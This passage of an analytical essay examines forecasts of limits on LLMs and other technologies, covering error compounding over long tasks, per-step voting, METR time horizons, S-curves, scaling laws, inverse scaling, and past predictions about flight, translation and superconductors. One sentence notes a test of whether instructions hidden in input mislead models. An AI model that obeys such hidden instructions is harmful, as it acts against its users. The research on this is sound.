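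In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearranged the formula to find how long a task can be before the success rate falls to a chosen level, s. If p is the accuracy per step, the length is ln s / ln p steps.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the feasible task ten times as long. On a test of single steps, though, going from 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy would look like hardly any progress.

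So even if all its assumptions hold, the formula doesn't set a maximum length. A model could solve the twenty-disk puzzle half the time if it made only one error in about 1.5 million moves. To get a ceiling, LeCun also needs a reason why e can't keep falling. In a Lex Fridman Podcast interview (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he said that developers can train a model to answer perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but that the remaining variety is too great to cover. That may be right, but it is an argument about unfamiliar questions, and a very long task can consist entirely of familiar steps.

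LeCun also said in the interview that treating the errors as independent was "a very strong assumption". Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and asks whether real systems meet its three conditions: the error rate stays constant, the errors are independent, and the model can't recover from a mistake.

### The error rate can rise along the way

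Sinha and colleagues used a task that needs no planning to test whether the rate stays constant. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But the best of them, a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts.

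The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the task went on. To test whether this was simply because the text was getting longer, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that either none or a chosen share were wrong. With a flawless history, very large models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more errors the researchers planted, the worse the models did. A model trained to predict text is likely to continue a list full of mistakes with another mistake. Larger models were just as prone to this effect.

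For ordinary models, LeCun's formula is too optimistic because it leaves out how one error leads to others. But the accuracy of Qwen3 reasoning models at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. These models worked out each turn afresh, without their earlier reasoning in their context. Removing the history also helped ordinary models, while telling them to check their answers helped only partly.

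The researchers then measured how many additions a model could do in one reply while staying at least 80% accurate. The limit was 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If their error rates were constant, that would be about one error in 9,800 steps for GPT-5 and one in 540 for Gemini. The supposed ceiling therefore varied widely among models available in the same year, though these figures don't carry over to real jobs, which are messier than adding up a list.

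### Errors that build up together

LeCun's formula also assumes that errors at each step are independent. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that such a formula fits the results of real models poorly. They propose that a model's attention is slightly off at every token, so it gives some weight to text it should ignore. These deviations add up, and the model writes a wrong token once their total passes a threshold. The deviations tend to point in the same direction because the model repeatedly processes similar tokens.

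Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers. One, r, measures the noise per token, and the other, q, is roughly the number of ways in which the answer can plausibly go wrong. For a task of length c, the formula is simplest when q is 2:

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²))

The table compares this with LeCun's formula, with both set to give 99% accuracy at 100 steps.

| Steps | Independent errors | Accumulating errors, q = 2 |
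|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 99% |
| 200 | 98% | 68% |
| 400 | 96% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 5% |

When errors accumulate, accuracy stays high for a while as tasks get longer, then drops steeply. On a graph, this can look as if the model has suddenly lost the ability to reason, although only the length of the task has changed.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, using two Gemini 2.5 models and DeepSeek's R1. One task was the Tower of Hanoi with the disks labelled in random order, so that the models couldn't reproduce a memorised solution. The prompt gave a simple rule for finding each move. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, following the curve the formula predicts. The researchers take this as evidence that small random errors caused the collapse, rather than a failure of reasoning.

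The fit is good but doesn't prove the explanation. A version of the formula in which the deviations are uncorrelated fits about as well, and the researchers chose theirs partly because it gives values of q that are easier to interpret. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. The researchers suspected the model was switching methods as the numbers got longer. When they made it follow a single digit-by-digit method, the formula fitted.

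Their account also led to a practical improvement. They told the smaller Gemini model to treat each number as a polynomial, so that every digit carried a label for its place. This helped the model attend to the right digits, and it multiplied better than the larger model did with an ordinary prompt. The noise therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

### Mistakes that don't last

A typist who hits the wrong key once in 100 strokes has about a 1 in 500 million chance of typing a 2,000-character page without a mistake. Typists still produce correct pages because they notice and fix their mistakes. An LLM can't delete a token, but a reasoning model can write that its last step was wrong and redo it.

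Being able to recover from errors makes a model much more likely to finish a long task. Suppose a model makes an error in 1% of its steps. Without recovery, it completes a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. If it catches and repairs 95% of its errors, only 0.05% of its steps leave a lasting mistake, and it succeeds about 61% of the time. Miranda concludes that if a formula with recoverable errors fits the data better, LeCun's algebra is still correct but doesn't describe these systems.

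Recovering from an error requires some sign that it happened. Programmers get plenty of signs, because faulty code crashes or fails its tests. But a wrong figure copied into a long report may cause no visible trouble until a reader relies on it.

### A million steps without an error

In November 2025, a team from Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin reported that its system had solved the Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. The system, described in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap, non-reasoning model.

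They made a separate call to the model for every move. Each call contained the strategy, the current disk positions and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting positions. Since the calls left out the rest of the history, the model couldn't lose track of its place in a long text.

The system then took a vote on every move. It collected replies until one answer was ahead of every other by k votes. Suppose that there are only two candidate answers and that each reply is independently right with probability p. For the right answer to win by three, the votes might come out right, right, right. The mirror image, in which the wrong answer wins, is wrong, wrong, wrong. The first sequence is (p / (1 − p))³ times as likely as the second. Longer sequences give the same ratio, because the winner always has exactly three more votes than the loser and the other votes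 cancel out. The odds that the right answer wins are therefore (p / (1 − p))ᵏ to 1, which gives:

failure per step = 1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))ᵏ)

The table shows the results for a model that is right 99% of the time.

| Lead required, k | Failures per step | Success over 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | practically never |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically never |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
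| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Each extra vote in the required lead divides the failure rate by about 99, so the lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. A task a thousand times as long needs one or two more votes per step. GPT-4.1 mini made errors on the order of one in 1,000 steps on this task, and at that rate a lead of three is enough for about 99.9% success.

Voting has to happen after every step. Sinha and colleagues had tried majority voting on complete answers and gained little. At 99% accuracy per step, almost no run of 1,000 steps is free of errors, so a vote on whole runs would hardly ever include a correct one.

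Meyerson and colleagues also discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or had the wrong format. Accuracy dropped to around 90% once a reply passed about 700 tokens, apparently because the reasoning had become muddled and repetitive. Discarding these replies mattered most on moves where the model was likely to repeat the same mistake, since voting works only if wrong replies are rare or differ from one another. Most moves needed only three valid replies, but one took 18 rounds.

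The result shows that a system built from error-prone LLM calls can complete a very long task. But every prompt contained the strategy, every step had the same form and exactly one correct answer, and the model never had to decide what to do next. The team made over three million calls to solve a puzzle that a short ordinary program solves in seconds. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only the execution of a plan, and that it isn't clear which important problems people can divide this way.

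### Steps that voting makes worse

Voting favors the model's most common answer, even when that answer is wrong. If the model gets a step right only 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, voting until one answer leads by three votes reduces its chance of success to 23%. Requiring a lead of ten reduces it to under 2%.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found such steps when it applied one-step calls and voting to Checker Jumping, another puzzle from the Apple study. With 12 checkers of each colour, the puzzle takes only 168 moves, and the prompt again contained the strategy, but OpenAI's o4-mini succeeded in just 16% of runs. Its error rate was close to zero on most moves but above 50% on a few, whereas on the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks it had stayed at or below 8% on every move. Because each call worked only from the current position, later calls could not correct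 a wrong move. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck.

Their remedy first asks the model for the next move several times and accepts it if all the replies agree. If they disagree, the model predicts eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and the system chooses the current move by a vote among these predictions. A wrong move often leads to an impossible position a few moves later, so the model may notice the mistake when it looks ahead. This method raised o4-mini's success rate with 12 checkers from 16% to 56%. It also solved the puzzle with 13 checkers in 76% of runs, although one-step calls had failed beyond 11. The system would still accept a wrong move if the model gave it in every reply.

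The difficult moves mostly varied from model to model, so the difficulty doesn't seem to be inherent in the puzzle, and mixing several models in one vote might help. The comparison with the million-step result isn't exact, because the models differed and Pushkin and Abbé did not discard suspicious replies. Even so, a method that had worked for a million easy moves broke down on a puzzle with fewer than 200, so a task's length alone is a poor guide to whether a system will fail.

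### Measuring the length of real tasks

Most work doesn't consist of identical, countable steps. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. That is the time a skilled person would need, and the model may finish much faster.

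To estimate a model's horizon, METR records how long experts take to do each task. The model then tries every task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the same curve gives an 80% horizon.

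The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested a simple interpretation of these results: a model has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. The chance of success then falls exponentially with the length of the task, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens, except that the failure rate counts only the errors the model doesn't repair. METR's paper attributes much of the growth in horizons to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

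A constant failure rate implies that the 80% horizon is 32% of the 50% horizon. METR originally estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at about an hour and its 80% horizon at about 15 minutes, or 25% as long. This is close to 32% but suggests a somewhat flatter curve of success rate against task length. The table compares the two curves for a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

| Human time for the task | Constant failure rate | Logistic curve with a ratio of 25% |
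|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| 4 hours | 84% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 160 hours | 0.1% | 9% |

The curves are hard to tell apart on short tasks and differ greatly on very long ones. A curve could be flatter than Ord's because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, so a model fails at some short tasks and succeeds at some long ones.

On both curves, high reliability requires a 50% horizon much longer than the task itself. A company that wanted 99% success on eight-hour tasks would need a model with a 50% horizon of about 550 hours (14 working weeks) on Ord's reading, or about 790 hours (20 working weeks) on the logistic curve. A headline horizon of 16 hours doesn't mean that anyone can safely hand over two days' work without checking it.

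Time horizons have grown quickly. In January 2026, METR (2026) used a new set of tasks to re-estimate the horizons of 14 models, putting GPT-5 at 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 at 320. A correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20%. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

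METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the tasks in its original set took people between one second and 16 hours. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, testers need both shorter tasks that it usually passes and longer ones that it usually fails. If the model passes most of the longest tasks, testers have to extend the curve beyond the data, and a few results can change the estimate a lot. The 16-hour limit therefore comes from the test, and a lack of higher figures wouldn't show that models had stopped improving. The measurements also come from software and research tasks, and a model's horizon in other kinds of work may be very different.

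### The model, the method or the task?

When a particular model works alone in a particular way, the task length at which it becomes unreliable is a limit of that design. Sinha and colleagues moved this limit by removing old answers, Raju and Netrapalli by rewriting a prompt, and Meyerson and colleagues by using voting, all without training a new model. LeCun's formula therefore doesn't establish a fundamental limit for LLMs, let alone for systems that contain them.

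The task determines which of these remedies are available. Voting on each step works only if someone can specify the steps in advance and the system can compare the answers. Recovery works only if evidence of a mistake appears in time to act on it. Software development often meets both conditions. A company that puts a model in charge of its strategy for the next five years meets neither, because competent advisers would disagree about the first step and nobody would know for years who was right. None of these experiments shows whether LLMs can do such work reliably.

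A forecaster can find out why a long task failed by rerunning the step where it failed many times on its own. If the model nearly always gets the step right, the long history probably caused the failure, and shorter contexts or voting across several attempts should help. If the model makes the same mistake nearly every time, voting won't help, and the step needs a different model, a tool or a person.

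## Can a performance curve reveal a ceiling?

When calculations and proofs don't settle the question, forecasters often plot a technology's performance over the years. If the gains are shrinking, they extend the curve until it flattens and call that level the ceiling. This method requires no physics or theory of why the technology fails, but most of the evidence about a ceiling appears only when the technology is already close to it.

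### The S-curve

Such forecasts usually use the S-curve, which the consultant Richard Foster popularised in 1986. *Choosing Technology* (Gans, Kearney and colleagues, 2020) summarises his argument. At first, engineers spend much of their effort on experiments and dead ends, so performance hardly improves. Once they have learned what works, the same effort brings much larger gains. The gains then shrink as the technology approaches its physical or architectural limits.

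Managers can use the curve to time a change of technology. A company whose product is near the flat top of the curve should move its research to a newer technology before a rival overtakes it. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) gives the rule of thumb that the best time to introduce a new process is when it is 3% complete and the old one is about 90% complete. To apply the rule, a manager has to know how high the old curve will go.

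Forecasters usually estimate this by fitting a logistic curve:

performance = M / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate and t₀ is the time when performance reaches half the ceiling. The table compares two logistic curves that start at 1 with exponential growth, which has no ceiling. All three use a growth rate of 0.5.

| Time | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
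|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| 8 | 36 | 52 | 55 |
| 12 | 80 | 288 | 403 |
| 16 | 97 | 749 | 2,981 |

At time 4, the two logistic curves differ by only 6%, although one ceiling is ten times as high as the other, because a ceiling slows growth in proportion to the fraction of the ceiling already reached. At a performance of 7, growth is 7% slower than at the start if the ceiling is 100, and 0.7% slower if it is 1,000. Ordinary measurement error can easily hide such a small difference. A steep curve is equally poor evidence that there is no ceiling, since the last two columns are still close at time 8.

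### How uncertain is a fitted ceiling?

Theodore Modis and Alain Debecker measured this uncertainty by fitting about 35,000 S-curves to simulated data. Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, reports that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the error in the ceiling will be under 20% with 90% confidence. (His 2007 article gives the confidence as 95%.)

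This is a fairly good result, but the first condition is hard to check because whether the data cover half of the curve depends on the height of the ceiling, which the forecaster is trying to estimate. Simulated data also come from a true logistic curve, which a real technology may not follow.

Even a 20% error in estimating the ceiling can matter. Suppose a manager estimates a ceiling of 100 and changes technology when performance reaches 90. If the ceiling is really 120, the old technology has reached only 75% of it. At a growth rate of 0.5 a year, it would have taken another 2.2 years to reach 90%.

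Modis, who had fitted more than 15,000 S-curves by 2007, warns that fitting programs generally put the ceiling too low. He tries to compensate by making several fits and keeping the one with the highest reasonable ceiling. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later, though he points out that this was within the expected error.

The choice of what to plot can matter more than the fit. Modis made two very different forecasts for Microsoft, one from its quarterly revenue and one from its total revenue since it was founded. He favoured the second and thought the company's market niche might be about half full, which would put its annual revenue near its peak. Microsoft's annual revenue has more than tripled since then, even after adjusting for inflation. Modis had allowed for an exception if the company changed so much that it effectively became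 a different species. Its move into cloud computing may count as such a change, but allowing that exception makes the forecast difficult to prove wrong.

### Long pauses and sudden jumps

Many technologies don't follow a single smooth curve. The marketing researchers Sood and Tellis describe long periods of no progress followed by big jumps. Gas-discharge lighting, for example, stagnated for many years and fell behind arc-discharge lighting, which improved every few years. After almost 20 years, a substantial improvement put gas discharge ahead again. An S-curve fitted during the pause would have wrongly suggested that gas discharge had reached its limit.

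Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, turned this pattern into a forecasting model called Step And Wait, which predicts the size of each jump and the time until the next. They compared it with eight other models on 25 technologies in six markets, and it predicted better than traditional smooth curves. They also found that technologies with long average waits kept making large jumps. Four years without improvement are therefore only weak evidence of a ceiling for a technology that has typically gone six years between improvements, but stronger evidence for one that used to improve every year.

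This shows that a flat stretch is a normal part of progress in many industries. Technologies may still have ceilings, because any jump may be the last.

The curve also depends on what companies choose to work on. Gans and colleagues compare two electric-car companies that used lithium-ion batteries. Better Place built its business around existing batteries, with stations where drivers could swap an empty battery for a full one. It sold fewer than 1,500 cars and closed in 2013. Tesla began with a luxury car, whose buyers cared less about price, and kept developing the batteries. Between 2010 and 2018, the cost of lithium-ion batteries fell by 90%. A curve drawn from Better Place's cars would have shown the results of the company's strategy rather than the limits of the battery.

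Batteries have chemical limits whatever their makers decide, so Gans and colleagues go too far when they suggest that strategy, not physics, limits long-term performance. But an observer who sees only the curve can't tell which of the two is the cause.

### The part of the loss that scaling can't remove

For LLMs, the best-known curves are scaling laws. They usually predict the loss, a penalty that increases as the model assigns a lower probability to the token that actually comes next. A common form is:

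loss = E + A × C^(−a)

C is the amount of computing used for training, and A and a are positive numbers fitted to the results. As C grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the loss approaches E, but E is not necessarily the ceiling on what LLMs can do.

But E measures how unpredictable the text is. Suppose part of a text lists the results of fair coin tosses. The best possible model gives heads and tails a probability of 50% each, and making it larger doesn't reduce its penalty on each toss. The same goes for an author's arbitrary choice between "big" and "large". If developers train and test on text with fewer coin tosses, E falls, although the models haven't become any more capable. E therefore applies only to predicting a particular data set, not to later training that rewards a model for solving problems.

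Accuracy on a task can follow a very different curve. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) at Apple propose this formula, in which B and b are again positive fitted numbers:

accuracy = exp(−B × C^(−b))

The table shows both formulas with invented but plausible numbers. E is 1.7, the removable part of the loss starts at 0.4, a is 0.15 and b is 0.3.

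| Training compute | Loss | Accuracy on a task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.10 | 10% |
| 10 | 1.98 | 32% |
| 100 | 1.90 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 1.84 | 75% |

By the last row, the loss is within about 8% of its floor, and each tenfold increase in computing reduces it by less than the one before. Yet accuracy has risen from 10% to 75% and could rise another 25 points. Someone who looked only at the loss might have concluded that more scaling would barely help.

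The formula for the loss gives a reason to expect an economic limit. With a at 0.15, halving the removable part of the loss takes about a hundred times as much computing. At some point developers will stop paying for that, whatever the value of E.

The accuracy formula can't show that there is no ceiling either, because Krajewski and colleagues assumed that accuracy would reach 100% with unlimited computing. They note that mislabelled or ambiguous questions can keep the real maximum below 100%, and they offer a version of the formula that allows for this. The shape of a fitted curve far beyond the data always depends partly on the choice of formula.

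### When larger models did worse

Some critics expected scaling to make certain failures worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest that researchers ran to find examples. They received 99 submissions and gave awards to 11 tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. The tasks were easy for people, who agreed with at least 98% of the official answers to each.

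In one task, the model had to repeat a sentence exactly, including a spelling mistake. Larger models were more likely to correct the mistake, perhaps because they had learned more firmly how sentences normally look. In another task, the model had to answer a question using a new definition of a familiar symbol, such as π set equal to 462.

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) repeated the tests with Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. Larger models still did worse on only four of the 11 tasks. On six others, performance fell and then rose again as size increased, and on the last it improved throughout.

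Wei and colleagues suggest that these tasks contain an easier "distractor" task. For instance, one set of questions had the word "not" inserted. A small model can't answer the questions, so it guesses. A medium-sized one knows the answer to the original question but overlooks the "not", so it does worse than guessing. A large one notices the "not" and answers correctly. They didn't test this explanation, and they call it speculative.

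Adding a single worked example to the prompt made the performance curves for three of the four remaining tasks U-shaped and the fourth flat. When the example also included written reasoning, models of every size got nearly all of one logic task right.

Wei and colleagues caution that a U-shaped curve doesn't mean a task is solved. The largest model often did no better than the smallest, and on several tasks even the best model was near chance or well below it. Most users don't give a model worked examples. The team also tested only four sizes of PaLM, so the upturn in a curve may depend on a single model.

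Trends can also reverse for the worse. One task tested whether instructions hidden in the input could mislead models. Performance improved as models grew, then declined in larger ones. The contest found real failures, but its results were little help in predicting which would last.

### How often do tasks follow a simple curve?

The prize tasks were unusual because contestants had searched for them. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) looked at 46 ordinary tasks from an earlier study. Downstream tasks are the ones people want a model to do, such as answering questions, rather than predicting text. Some researchers had claimed that performance on these tasks follows a straight line when plotted against a suitably transformed loss. Lourie and colleagues found a close fit for only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%. On the rest, performance got worse with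 scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear curve, or had no trend.

The same task could also produce different curves in different studies. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, gave an irregular curve in one study and a clean one in another, which used a different number of answer choices, among other changes. BoolQ, a reading test, showed a trend in the first study, which covered a wider range of models, but not in the second, whose models were too similar to reveal it. An apparent plateau can therefore mean that the tested systems differ too little for any improvement to show.

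Krajewski and colleagues are more optimistic. They fitted their accuracy formula to smaller training runs and used it to predict accuracy in runs with up to 6.7 times as much computing. Across 12 popular benchmarks, the average error was about 2 percentage points. The two results are compatible because they trained all their models in a consistent way and left out results close to chance when fitting the curve. Accuracy can be quite predictable when the training method stays the same and the extrapolation is short, but a forecast for the next five years has to extrapolate further and across changes in training methods.

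In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), Hu, Pan and colleagues trained a small neural network, instead of looking for one formula, to predict how a language model's scores will develop from the first fifth of its training run. On 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves. The logistic curves did about four times worse on unfamiliar kinds of model than on repeat runs of familiar ones. These predictions are useful to a developer deciding whether to finish a training run, but they are little help in judging models that nobody has started to train.

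### What a given amount of computing can buy

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate how well a model can do after all its training, given the computing used in the first stage. They collected results on six benchmarks for about 7,000 models released between 2022 and 2026. For each level of computing, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed, which removes much of the noise from badly trained models. Among models that had only gone through the first stage, those trained with more computing quite often scored lower than those trained with less. The scores of the best fully trained models rose much more consistently with computing.

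These top scores followed an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of the amount of computing. With 10²⁴ operations, for example, the estimated attainable score was 83% on a test of following instructions and 56% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. On four of the six benchmarks, a curve fitted to one group of models also described the next group well. The groups were only about three months apart, so this tests short-term stability.

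Mathematics was the main exception. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated attainable score on a set of hard mathematics problems rose from 3% at the start of the period to 94% at the end, though both figures are rough because they come from the two ends of a fitted trend. On MMLU-Pro, the estimate rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear advantage. Before better training shifted the whole curve for mathematics, a forecaster could have fitted the early scores well and still wrongly concluded that a model of this size would never solve such problems.

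Zhang and colleagues accept that a new kind of training or model design could do the same on the other benchmarks. Their curves are best read as describing what current methods achieve. When new models repeatedly score above the curve, the methods have changed and the old ceiling no longer applies.

### The slowdown of 2024

In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining, the first stage of training, had plateaued. Other press reports that month described disappointing gains from OpenAI's next large model. Many commentators concluded that LLMs were reaching a limit.

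By then, developers had begun to scale other parts of the process. That September, OpenAI had previewed o1, a reasoning model trained with rewards. Developers could now improve results by spending more on this later training or by letting the model work longer on each question.

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures what happened next across many benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together, so a hard new test can extend the scale after models have mastered an older one. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024. It reached 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The best score therefore rose 16.5 points in the 21 months before December 2024 and about 25 points in the 21 months after it. METR's time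 horizons also grew quickly over this period.

The index's points have no natural unit, and it covers only what benchmarks test. Spending on AI also rose steeply, so steady gains per year could hide falling gains per dollar. This matters because Foster's argument is about effort. The index also doesn't separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training. Sutskever may have been right that pretraining was giving smaller returns, but it was a mistake to treat a plateau in one method as a ceiling on LLMs. Training with rewards may also level off one day, and the index can't show when.

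### When a plateau should change a forecast

A performance curve may flatten because the test is saturated, so this should be ruled out first. Suppose a model makes half as many errors each year. Its scores might be 80%, 90%, 95% and 97.5%, so the yearly gains shrink from 10 points to 2.5 although the model is still improving at the same rate. Faulty questions can also flatten the curve well below 100%. Plotting the error rate on a logarithmic scale helps with the shrinking gains, and a harder test helps with both problems.

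A forecaster should next check whether effort has fallen. As Henderson warned, a technology can stop improving because companies have moved their money and engineers elsewhere. Delays for legal or safety reasons can also flatten a curve plotted against time. Plotting performance against money spent or computing power used avoids this problem, though those figures are often secret. The forecaster should also check whether developers have simply changed what they are scaling, as they did in 2024.

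A plateau that survives these checks deserves weight as evidence of a ceiling when it appears on several measures, occurs while effort is rising, continues after people have tried substantially different methods, and lasts longer than the technology's earlier pauses. A single flat benchmark meets none of these conditions. If only one method has stalled, forecasters should lower their forecast for that method and find out how much people have invested in the alternatives.

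The long plateau in solid silica fibre, which agreed with the calculated scattering, was much stronger evidence of a ceiling than anything available about LLMs in 2024. But the curve contained no information about hollow fibres.

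## Which predicted limits held, and which fell?

Many predictions of limits are now old enough to check. Comparing them fairly requires four facts about each: who predicted what, what their argument was, what happened, and which assumption decided the outcome.

### Flight

In September 1901 Simon Newcomb, one of the best-known American astronomers of his time, argued in *Is the Airship Coming?* that large flying machines would be too heavy for their wings to lift. Doubling every dimension of a machine makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area. Newcomb concluded that the first successful flyer would be made by a watchmaker and carry nothing heavier than an insect, and that a machine able to carry a man would need "some new metal or some new force".

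He repeated his doubts in a magazine article of 22 October 1903, after Samuel Langley's flying machine had failed on its first launch and eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew. In a passage quoted by Today in Science History, he asked whether flight might be a problem people would have to give up, like squaring the circle.

Newcomb's geometry was correct, but he left out speed. At a given air density and wing angle, a wing's lift is:

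lift = constant × wing area × speed²

A machine of twice the size has to lift eight times the weight with four times the wing area, so it must fly about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of 2). The geometry sets a minimum speed rather than a maximum size. With its pilot, the Wrights' machine weighed about 7 kilograms per square metre of wing. A fully loaded Airbus A380 weighs about 680 kilograms per square metre of wing and flies much faster.

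Newcomb also treated a wing as a rigid sheet. He wanted a metal so light and stiff that a sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick would not bend and would weigh no more than a ton. An aluminium sheet of that size weighs about 1.1 tonnes, close to his limit, but it bends easily. The Wrights stretched cloth over wooden frames and braced two wings against each other with struts and wires, which made the wings stiff without a new metal.

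Newcomb's other objection was that a machine held up by speed could never stop safely. Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) reprints the passage, in which the aeroplane falls "a dead mass" once it stops. Newcomb could have checked this objection against existing evidence, since the German engineer Otto Lilienthal had made about 2,000 glides without an engine in the 1890s, usually landing on his feet.

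### Machine translation

The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had worked on machine translation since 1951. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), he asked how a computer would translate "The box was in the pen" in a story about a boy who finds his toy box. A reader knows the box is too big for a writing pen, so "pen" must mean a playpen. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to work this out.

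His colleagues suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge. He replied that it would need a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical". Even that would not be enough, because people know endlessly many facts by inference. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. Nobody had seriously proposed a way to make a machine draw such inferences when a person would.

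Bar-Hillel also warned against mistaking partial success for near completion. A twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible English versions, and a program might reduce them to about 80. Going from 32,768 versions to 80 eliminates more than 99.7% of them, but the uncertainty measured in bits falls only from 15 to 6.3, so about 40% of it remains. He expected the last few per cent of the work to stay out of reach.

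Bar-Hillel (1962) was firmer still, writing that the quality of fully automatic translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators". In 1966 ALPAC, a committee advising the US government, found machine translation slower, less accurate and about twice as expensive as human translation, and saw no prospect of useful results any time soon. American funding for machine translation then collapsed.

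Current LLMs can translate the sentence about the pen correctly, but it is so famous that it may have been in their training data. The Winograd schemas are better evidence. They are sentences with ambiguous pronouns, such as one about a trophy that doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and resolving them takes the same kind of knowledge about sizes and ordinary life. By 2019, language models resolved about 90% of the original set correctly.

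Bar-Hillel was right that translation takes knowledge that isn't in a dictionary, but he wrongly assumed that people would have to put it into the machine. Neural networks learn much of this knowledge from huge amounts of text, a method that descends from the statistical approach. *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, the survey that included his argument as an appendix, has a section criticising the "overestimation of statistics".

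His argument did well as a forecast for a limited period, however. In the 1960 version he said only that the goal was out of reach for "the foreseeable future", and recommended that machines and human editors work together. A government office that followed this advice would have been right for several decades. Many translation companies still have people check machine output when mistakes are expensive.

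### Superconductors

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain transition temperature. Physicists measure this in kelvins (K), the number of degrees above absolute zero. In conventional superconductors, vibrations of the crystal make the electrons pair up. In 1968 William McMillan of Bell Labs published a formula for the transition temperature. Without the term for the repulsion between electrons, it is roughly:

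transition temperature ∝ vibration frequency × exp(−(1 + λ) / λ)

Here λ measures how strongly the vibrations act on the electrons. A softer crystal vibrates more slowly, which lowers the first factor, but it also has a larger λ, which raises the second. For a given class of materials, the frequency is proportional to 1/√λ, so the temperature peaks at λ = 2. It is 86% of the peak at λ = 1 and 73% at λ = 8.

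McMillan used this peak to estimate a separate maximum for each of several classes of material. Zheng and Zheng (2020), in *Notes on superconducting hydrides*, list these maximums as 9.2 K for materials like lead, 22 K for those like niobium, and 28 K and 40 K for two families of alloys. They point out that he never gave a ceiling for superconductors in general. Others did, but they disagreed on the number. Physicists often remember it as 30 K, while the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2020) gives the "McMillan Limit" as about 39 K.

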